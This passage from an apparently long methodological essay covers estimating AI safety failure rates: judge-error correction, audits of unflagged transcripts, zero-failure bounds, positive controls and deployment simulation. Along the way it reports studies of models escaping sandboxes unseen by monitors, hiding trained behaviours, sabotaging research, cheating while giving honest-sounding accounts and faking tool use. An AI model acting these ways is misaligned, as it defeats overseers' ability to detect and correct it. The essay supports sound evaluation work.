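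A test that finds no failures may still have missed some. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they detected that they were being tested.

More realistic tests help somewhat. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the starting instructions and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic has no firm evidence yet on how much they reduce recognition that models don't state. For most models, misbehaviour stayed about as common as before. Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but after reading the transcripts, the researchers thought this was likely because the opportunities for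 misconduct now came later and amid more mundane material, and some models missed them. A model that misses an opportunity for misconduct hasn't shown that it would decline it, so a developer who makes a test subtler also has to check that models still notice the opportunities.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

A judge makes two kinds of error. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable responses that it leaves unflagged. Let θ be the true failure rate among the responses, *p* the share that the judge flags, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The flagged responses are real failures that the judge caught plus acceptable responses that it flagged by mistake:

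*p* = *Se* × θ + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3% of responses. The corrected failure rate is

(0.03 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.78 = 1.3%

The judge flagged 30 of 1,000 responses. About 10 of those are real failures and 20 are false alarms. The judge also missed two or three other failures, about a fifth of the total. The reported failure rate is still more than twice the true rate because the false alarms outnumber the missed failures.

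Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − *Sp*)/(2 − *Se* − *Sp*) and too low when it is above that value, which is 9% for this judge. Failure rates in safety tests are often lower than 9%, so false alarms will often outnumber missed failures.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.98, the corrected rate would be zero, and if it were 0.99, the rate would be 2.5%. A developer has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a sample labeled by hand. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test. With 1,000 test responses and a calibration set of 100 failures and 500 acceptable responses, the interval for the example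 runs from 0 to 3.4%.

Recent studies have run into this problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, used a model to judge whether points from different reviewers were similar. The model was right about 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the correction turns every raw rate up to 3.2% into zero. But three errors in 94 pairs are compatible with a true false alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels to estimate specificity on one dataset. Three of its four corrected rates on that dataset were below zero, and the study kept the raw rates as its main result.

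Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines when the correction makes the estimate worse. The correction's denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable responses at the same rate. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator. The results on the estimator in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore require a nonzero *J*.

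Comparing two models is riskier, because developers may calibrate the judge on one model and reuse the result for the other. Lee and colleagues prove that the corrected rate stays unbiased when the mix of cases changes, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is really a failure. Fiedler tested this condition on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same calibration for both models gave a confidently negative difference between them when the true difference was positive.

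The earlier example of two equally unsafe models, with raw rates of 46% and 60% where both should have been 50%, shows how shared calibration can mislead. Suppose the developer corrects both rates with the judge's figures for the first model, on which it flagged 76% of successful attacks and 16% of unsuccessful ones. The first model comes out at 50%, which is right, but the second comes out at

(0.60 − 0.16)/0.60 = 73%

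The correction has widened a false gap from 14 points to 23. Fiedler proposes checking whether *J* differs between the models before using one calibration set for both, and calls this check necessary but not sufficient. Here, *J* is 0.6 for both models, so the check would not reveal the problem. The developer has to compare sensitivity and specificity separately across the two models.

Labeling a sample of each model's responses avoids the assumption that the judge treats all models alike. One method that uses such samples, PPI++, starts from the failure rate that people found in the labeled sample and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's rates on the test and on that sample. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was less biased than the shared correction when the judge treated the models differently, and more stable when the judge was poor.

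### What Bloom's judge check measured

Gupta and colleagues tested 11 models as judges for Bloom by comparing their scores with human scores on 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus and the human readers agreed most consistently on transcripts with very low or very high scores. The researchers found no systematic error in the few cases of major disagreement. Some of those transcripts were full of jargon, and in others the behaviour was borderline. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying Opus's and Sonnet's mistakes, which they say is probably part of the reason these two models did best.

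This is good evidence that the judge ranks transcripts in roughly the right order. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.75 to 0.92. But a rank correlation can't be used in the Rogan-Gladen formula. A judge that scored every transcript two points below the human readers would correlate perfectly with them but miss every failure they scored 7 or 8, because Bloom counts only scores of 7 or more. The sample is also small for estimating sensitivity. If half the transcripts had been failures and the judge had caught all 20, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 83%. With three or four transcripts per behaviour, the check also can't show whether the judge is worse at recognising some behaviours than others.

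Judges also differ in consistency. Gupta and colleagues had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied considerably. A consistent judge makes results easier to reproduce, but if it misses a failure once, it will keep missing it.

Some failures may be getting harder for any judge to detect. In another of AISI's December tests, reported by 凤凰网科技, models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures don't give the monitor's sensitivity, because the other 55% includes both attempts that failed and attempts that the monitor caught. The researchers had told the models to escape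 and had switched off Mythos 5.2's safeguards.

### When people read only the flagged transcripts

Reading transcripts takes time, so reviewers tend to start with the ones the judge flagged, and many teams presumably stop there. They learn how many flags were right but nothing about the failures the judge missed. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. If only patients who screen positive get the definitive test, every confirmed case will have screened positive, and the screening will seem to catch every case. In PU terms, the confirmed failures are labeled positives and the unflagged transcripts are unlabeled.

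Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator, staff came across a set of transcripts that the company had missed when assembling the original group, and this set contained a fourth incident.

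Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is fairly reassuring, because an attack over the internet would usually leave such signs. But finding all four would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 40% even if they were a random sample of all incidents, and they were not, because earlier searches had already been able to find them.

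UK AISI took more care with a monitor for cheating, testing it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. It describes its published rates as lower bounds. Examples that people can spot may also be easier for a monitor to catch, so the estimate of missed cases could be too low.

### Auditing the unflagged transcripts

A developer can estimate how many failures the judge missed by reading a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 transcripts from a test and flags 200. People then read all 200 flagged transcripts and a random 200 of the others.

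| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 200 | 9,800 |
| Transcripts that people read | 200 | 200 |
| Failures they found | 150 | 2 |
| Estimated failures in the whole group | 150 | 98 |

Two failures in 200 is 1%, and 1% of 9,800 is 98. The judge's estimated recall is therefore

150/(150 + 98) = 60%

A developer who read only the flagged transcripts would have seen that three quarters of the flags were right and might have thought the judge was good.

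The estimate of 98 missed failures depends on two failures found in 200 unflagged transcripts. The exact 95% interval for that share runs from 0.12% to 3.6%, which means between 12 and about 350 missed failures, so recall could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. If people read 2,000 unflagged transcripts and found 20 failures, the estimate would still be 98, but the interval for recall would narrow to between 50% and 71%. They would have to read ten times as many transcripts, most of which would contain no failures.

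The calculation assumes that readers recognise a failure when they see one, which peralice nearly failed to do. When the graders marked a few of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them and at first took the flags for false alarms, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. Looking more closely, peralice found that the numbers in the model's code differed from those in its account. A reviewer who only skimmed the runs would have removed correct flags from the count.

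The audit also applies only to cases in the test. Its estimate of the judge's recall can replace the illustrative 85% in the fraud example. If that judge's recall were also 60%, overall recall would fall from 32% to 23%. To learn about failures the test never reached, a developer has to sample real conversations too.

### Ranking the false alarms of agent monitors

False alarms use up time that people could spend on unflagged transcripts. Yan and colleagues (October 2026) apply PU learning directly to this part of the problem by ranking agent safety alarms. In their work, "positive" means safe.

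The tests covered four combinations of three monitors and two benchmarks and produced 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. Each combination had a separate set of unlabeled alarms for training and 40 runs verified as safe, all of which the monitor had accepted.

The method tries to compensate for this biased selection. It first trains a classifier to distinguish accepted safe runs from alarms, which locates the monitor's decision boundary. It then shifts the safe examples towards that boundary, so that they look more like safe runs that the monitor wrongly flagged, and reduces the penalty for scoring a plausible false alarm as safe. Next, it trains three models from different random starting points and uses their median ranking to help train a final model. Finally, it adjusts the ranking using similarities between groups of runs.

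The table shows the average score and the number of false alarms reviewers would find near the front of the queue. A random order would get an average score of about 0.49.

| Order of the queue | Average score | False alarms in the first 27 | False alarms in the first 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's own scores | 0.53 | 12 | 50 |
| SAR-EM | 0.54 | 12 | 52 |
| Second opinion from a small language model | 0.58 | 18 | 50 |
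| PULDA, the best existing PU method | 0.59 | 17 | 53 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 0.64 | 23 | 65 |

SAR-EM is Bekker and colleagues' method for estimating labeling probabilities that vary from one positive example to another. It hardly improved on the monitor's own scores, probably because a safe run that raised an alarm had no chance of becoming a labeled example, so weighting couldn't help.

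On a larger set of 4,054 alarms, of which 638 were false, the new method found 94 false alarms in the first 5% of the queue and PULDA found 66. That is a clear improvement, but more than half of the new method's first 5% were genuine, so a developer who dismissed them all automatically would have discarded over 100 real warnings. Yan and colleagues warn that a highly ranked run isn't necessarily safe, and they leave the monitor's decisions unchanged.

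Yan and colleagues also don't claim to estimate what share of alarms are false. Their method does calculate something that looks like an estimate, by comparing how often alarms and verified safe runs fall in the region most typical of safe runs. If the verified runs were a fair sample, a ratio like this would put an upper limit on the class prior, as it does under SCAR. It came out between 1% and 2.4% in the four combinations, while the true share of false alarms was 22 to 45 times as high, so these biased positives would have been useless for estimating that share. They were still enough to improve the ranking. The method uses the figure only to decide how many alarms to treat gently in training, and the rankings changed little when Yan and colleagues halved it or multiplied it by eight.

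The method also does not look for unsafe runs that the monitor accepted, because its queue contains only alarms. Finding such runs would still require reading a sample of the runs that raised no alarm.

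## What does a test with no failures show?

Suppose the developer in the fraud example retrains the model and runs the same 1,000 generated items again. This time the model passes all of them, and the judge makes no mistakes. A model that fails occasionally could also pass every item by luck, so the developer can't conclude from this result that the failure rate is zero.

### The zero-failure bound

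If a model fails in a share *p* of cases and the items are independent draws, its chance of passing *n* items in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996, rounded up. For 1,000 items, the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. A model that fails more often than that would pass all 1,000 items less than 5% of the time.

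Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a death rate of up to 3%.

Kaur applies the exact formula to AdvBench. If a model gives no harmful response to the 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. This limit applies to prompts drawn in the same way as those 520, which for a generated test means other items the same generator would write. Kaur adds that without an assumption linking the test to real use, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in real use, because all the failures could occur in situations that make up most of real use but that the test almost never samples.

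### A clean result in the fraud example

The 0.3% limit doesn't apply to real fraud conversations because the generator didn't write each kind as often as it occurs. The developer instead has to calculate a limit for each kind and weight it by that kind's share of relevant conversations.

| Kind of conversation | Items passed | Upper limit | Share of relevant conversations | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
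| Direct request | 900 | 0.33% | 60% | 0.2 points |
| Drift over many turns | 100 | 3% | 30% | 0.9 points |
| Work through tools | None tested | 100% | 10% | 10 points |
| Total | 1,000 | | 100% | 11.1 points |

The failure rate could therefore be as high as 11%, and nearly all of that comes from the kind of conversation for which the test has no items. If the retrained model still fails in 40% of conversations with tools, its true failure rate is at least 4%, more than ten times the 0.3% limit.

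Adding the limits is a rough method. Each of the two tested limits has its own 5% chance of being wrong. But the sum also assumes that both failure rates are at their limits at once, which would make passing every item very unlikely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. A better method is to find the highest overall failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 items. This gives 10.9%, so the refinement makes little difference while tools are untested. If the model also passed 30 realistic items with tools, the total would fall to about 2%.

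### How strong is the evidence?

Kaur asks how far a clean result should change someone's beliefs. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is *p* and that it is half of *p*. A clean result is more likely under the lower rate, by a factor of

[(1 − *p*/2)/(1 − *p*)]<sup>n</sup>

This is a *likelihood ratio*, and it multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate. With 520 items and *p* at 1 in 100, the factor is about 14. With *p* at 1 in 10,000 it is 1.03, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still think them about equally likely afterwards. The next table gives the number of clean, independent items needed for a stronger conclusion.

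| Standard | *p* = 1 in 100 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds shift by a factor of 2 | 138 | 13,862 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 46,049 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 92,097 |
| A model that fails at rate *p* has less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 29,956 |

The factor a regulator should require depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a factor of 100. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, even a factor of 2 takes 138,629 items, more than the 100,000 Kaur treats as a practical maximum. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence rather than larger benchmarks.

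The comparison is limited because it considers only two failure rates. After 915 items with no failures, the odds favour 0.5% over 1% by 100 to 1. But a model that failed 0.5% of the time would pass all 915 items only about 1% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower than both.

The same method can compare a clean result with a single failure. A failure on one item is twice as likely at rate *p* as at half of *p*, but the passes on the other items favour the lower rate. When *p* is small, a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of about e<sup>np/2</sup>, and a single failure favours the higher rate by a factor of about 2e<sup>−np/2</sup>. These factors are equal when *p* = ln 2/*n*, or about 0.7/*n*, which is 0.13% for 520 items. Below this rate, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher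 rate, while a clean result lowers them by about 3%.

Kaur correctly stresses that at failure rates above 0.13%, a result with no failures is the stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.4 at a rate of 1%. But at 1%, a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five of the 520 items.

### When the items are variants of each other

The bound and the sample sizes assume independent items. If a model passes one fake-invoice request, it will probably pass the same request with another company's name, so the second pass adds little. Survey statisticians allow for this with an *effective sample size*:

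*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of variants of each idea, and ρ measures how strongly the results for variants of the same idea agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the 1,000 fraud items were 25 variants each of 40 ideas and ρ were only 0.1, they would give as much information as about 294 independent items, and the zero-failure limit would rise from 0.3% to about 1%.

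Some current tests repeat a few scenarios many times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 automated audits per model, with 20 runs of each of 16 scenarios. If a model passed all 320, the ordinary limit would be 0.9%. If every run of a scenario had the same outcome, there would be only 16 independent results and the limit would be 17%. With ρ at 0.1, the effective sample size is 110 and the limit is about 2.7%. Kaur cautions that using the effective sample size this way is an approximation, and recommends a statistical model in which the failure rate differs between groups of items. That model gives a limit of about 1.7% for these numbers.

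A developer can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every outcome is the same. The developer has to take ρ from a test in which some models failed, or report the bound for several values of ρ. The bound should also use only the audits that remain after exclusions. The Beam report, for example, excludes audits in which the model seemed aware of the test, audits with an invalid setup, and audits that never reached the decision point.

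The definition of a trial also matters. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response in five tries, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users. With an adaptive auditor such as Petri, Kaur would count a whole campaign as one trial, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

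### Testing the test on a model that misbehaves

A clean result is also weak evidence if the test would have missed the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects as well as how many patients they studied. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* accounts for this in its formula by multiplying the share of cases that are infected by the share of those that the diagnostic test detects. If a safety test with *n* items detects a share *d* of failures and raises no false alarms, the zero-failure limit becomes about 3/(*nd*). With 1,000 items, a test that detects half of the failures would have a limit of 0.6%.

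To measure the detection rate, a developer needs a *positive control*, a model already known to misbehave. Kaur argues that nobody can weigh a clean result without one. The developer also needs to know how often the test flags an acceptable model. In an invented example, a red-teaming campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single clean campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, because 90% of safe models would pass and only 10% of unsafe ones would. If the campaign also found harm in 85% of safe models, the factor would be only 1.5. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a test informative. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost never report the detection rate.

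*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the original model gave no misaligned responses in 400 attempts. Three models that other researchers had made misaligned gave them at rates of 6.7%, 17.5% and 29.2% in a short sample. A model with the lowest of these rates would have only a 5% chance of giving 43 acceptable responses in a row, so 400 are strong evidence that the original model doesn't have that problem to that degree. They are much weaker evidence that it doesn't misbehave in some other way.

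There may be no real examples of rare and serious behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but all the ones that people reviewed were false alarms. The researchers found it hard to tune the grader without any confirmed sabotage, so they relied on human reviewers. They acknowledge that their tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of getting away with it.

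*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues) supplements its ordinary test with one that starts the model partway through a task where earlier actions have already begun to undermine the research. This tests whether the model will continue the sabotage, which may reveal a willingness that the ordinary test doesn't. But it doesn't measure how often the ordinary test would detect a model that starts sabotage by itself.

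### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

Gupta and colleagues instructed ten models to behave oddly, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary versions. These ten models were positive controls. The researchers ran 50 rollouts on each version, repeated this three times, and hid the instruction from the models that ran and judged the conversations.

However, they gave Bloom and the altered models exactly the same description of the behaviour, so the scenarios were bound to suit it. A developer looking for a natural failure may describe it wrongly or not know that it exists. The altered models were also given the description in every conversation, whereas a natural failure may need unusual circumstances. If a behaviour appears in 1% of scenarios, there is a 60% chance that it will not appear in any of 50 independent scenarios.

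Detection is much less reliable when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting to it. Nine of the 14 are among Bloom's ten. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across its tools, the rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A detection rate measured on one group would have been badly wrong for the other, and nobody knows which group natural failures resemble more. Sheshadri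 and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, recognisable part of a model, so behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find than any they planted.

One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found it through ordinary questioning. Another tool had the model write the user's messages, and some of these invented users said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Without the clue, the investigator was in the same position as the fraud generator that never writes about tools.

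Anthropic has also tried positive controls on its own audit procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but it got lost among about 2,100 others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

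Five models are too few to measure how well the audit works. It caught all three saboteurs and cleared both benign models, but its detection rate could still be as low as 37% and its false alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs also did not try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

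### What a developer may claim

A single confirmed failure proves that the model can fail in that way. In PU terms, it is a labeled positive, whatever the unlabeled cases turn out to be. The proof doesn't require negatives or a fair sample, but the developer must rule out a false alarm by having a person check the response and, if possible, by reproducing it.

iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs from AISI's July 2026 cybersecurity tests. These failures certainly happened, and no number of clean runs would change that. But 10 out of 122 is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because the runs involved seven models and two cyber challenges, and the models' safety filters were off (Willison, 2026, *Incident Report*).

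Disease surveys have the same asymmetry. According to *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, if every test in a well-designed survey is negative, officials can conclude with a stated confidence that a disease is rarer than some threshold. One positive test doesn't let them conclude that the disease is more common than the threshold.

For the fraud example, the developer could make the following claims.

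| Result | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| One failure, confirmed by a person | The model can fail in this way |
| 19 failures in 1,000 independent items | The model fails on about 1% to 3% of what this generator writes |
| No failures in 1,000 independent items | The model fails on less than about 0.3% of what this generator writes |
| The same clean result, with the share of each kind in real use known | The model fails in less than about 11% of relevant conversations, if the items resemble real conversations of their kind |
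| The same clean result, on a test that reliably detects a known misbehaving model | The model probably doesn't misbehave in the same way and as often as that model |

Published reports rarely give enough information to check such claims. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact number of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the results of related items were correlated.

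## What do real conversations and random audits add?

Several calculations in the fraud example required each kind's share of the relevant conversations. Those shares have to come from real use, and so does the unlabeled sample that PU methods need. The log of 100,000 conversations is such a sample. A developer can replay the conversations with a new model to see how it responds, or have people label a random part of the log to get real negatives as well as positives.

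### Replaying conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's replay method, called *Deployment Simulation*. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and delete everything after each one. The new model writes the next reply. A grader, which is another model with fixed instructions, checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

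The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which people may well prefer for sensitive subjects. The target population is therefore a filtered part of ChatGPT use.

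The researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven are kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

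### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main comparison is with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts chosen because they had caused failures. The comparison covers nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases, or 27 changes. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common.

| Change in the real rate | Number of changes | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
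|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Simulation did much better than Challenging Prompts on large changes and no better on small ones. Three of the six errors that Challenging Prompts made on large changes concerned extremism. Every model had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, so the test couldn't show a change in either direction, while the real rate rose from about 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. On the other ten large changes the gap was much smaller, with simulation right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. Only four of the 13 large changes concern GPT-5.4, and the researchers made their predictions for the other nine after the fact.

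Simulation also predicts the rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, such as forecasting 15 cases per 100,000 when the real number is 10. Over 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, and last year's rates would also correlate well with this year's.

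A fairer test compares simulation with a forecast that nothing will change. Simulation didn't beat that forecast for GPT-5.4. It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (*p* = 0.66). Its initial results were better, at 12 of 20 and *p* = 0.20, but the researchers had miscopied one of the old rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. Correcting this made the no-change forecast more accurate. They also corrected a mistake in the rate estimates based on Challenging Prompts. Simulation still beat those estimates for six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

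Simulation beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 categories in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows before a release which categories those will be, and choosing them afterwards selects the cases where assuming no change is bound to do badly. The results support using simulation to warn of large changes, but not yet replacing the last model's rates with simulated ones.

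### The 21-fold miss

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, down 85% from the previous model's rate of 11.0. The actual rate was 35.2, about three times the previous model's.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any remaining difference from its real rate must have come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors were of this type, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was that it generated replies with different software from the software that serves real users. It has since fixed this, and if the suspicion is right,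 later forecasts should be considerably better.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replays can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of that model's simulated conversations would have found it before release. The researchers ran this check in hindsight, on one fairly common behaviour, and call it limited evidence.

Researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations for GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They concluded that none occurs in more than about 0.003% of cases. A kind that common would appear 20 times on average, with at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten such kinds, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The calculation assumes that the audit finds every kind that appears at least ten times, which nobody has measured. The 0.003% figure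 therefore has the same weakness as any clean result without a positive control.

Conversations with tools are harder to replay. In the fraud example, the developer can't let an unreleased model send real invoices. OpenAI's solution is to have another model simulate the tools. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's staff. They gave the simulating model the original session, the code at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared a real and a simulated continuation and had to say which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without this extra information and 49.5% with it, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. However, few developers have such complete records of their users' work, and the researchers used only sessions for which they had all the code.

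### Public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, published on OpenAI's research blog, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat. This dataset contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, collected by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models, graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the results with real-world rates.

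The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of three to four. For the eight categories of misalignment, such as concealing uncertainty, the average error was a factor of 3.6 when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 4.0 when it couldn't, as most outsiders couldn't. Ninety-five percent of all forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, since their rates differed by up to four orders of magnitude. WildChat was less useful for comparing models. In the main Deployment Simulation paper, forecasts from WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

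For the six categories most closely connected with tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times those in the other categories. This figure and the average of 3.6 can't be the same kind of average, because all six are among the eight categories of misalignment. Forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for chance in rare events. This is probably because WildChat contains little of this kind of use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. So although WildChat is real data, it has much the same gap as the fraud generator for a developer worried about tools.

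### Why did WildChat and Petri agree?

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. They asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor. The two rankings of these 11 models had a correlation of 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

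This is surprising because Petri's conversations are entirely model-written and designed to provoke serious misconduct, such as deception or undermining human oversight, while WildChat is mostly short, everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Everyday behaviour may reflect a general tendency that also governs high-stakes behaviour. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on everyday failures, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case both methods measure general quality and provide little evidence about serious misconduct.

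A researcher could start to separate these explanations by ranking the models on Petri's scores for serious misconduct alone. If the agreement with WildChat disappeared, the second explanation would look more likely. Release dates may also account for some of the agreement, since both methods showed a similar trend over time. Any two measures whose scores improve with each generation of models will rank those models alike. Sheahan and Carroll add that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing that judge with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

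Under any of these explanations, two tests can agree because they both omit the same kinds of cases. For example, a set of everyday chats without tools would have ranked the hypothetical models A and B in the same wrong order as the generated test.

### What real conversations can't show

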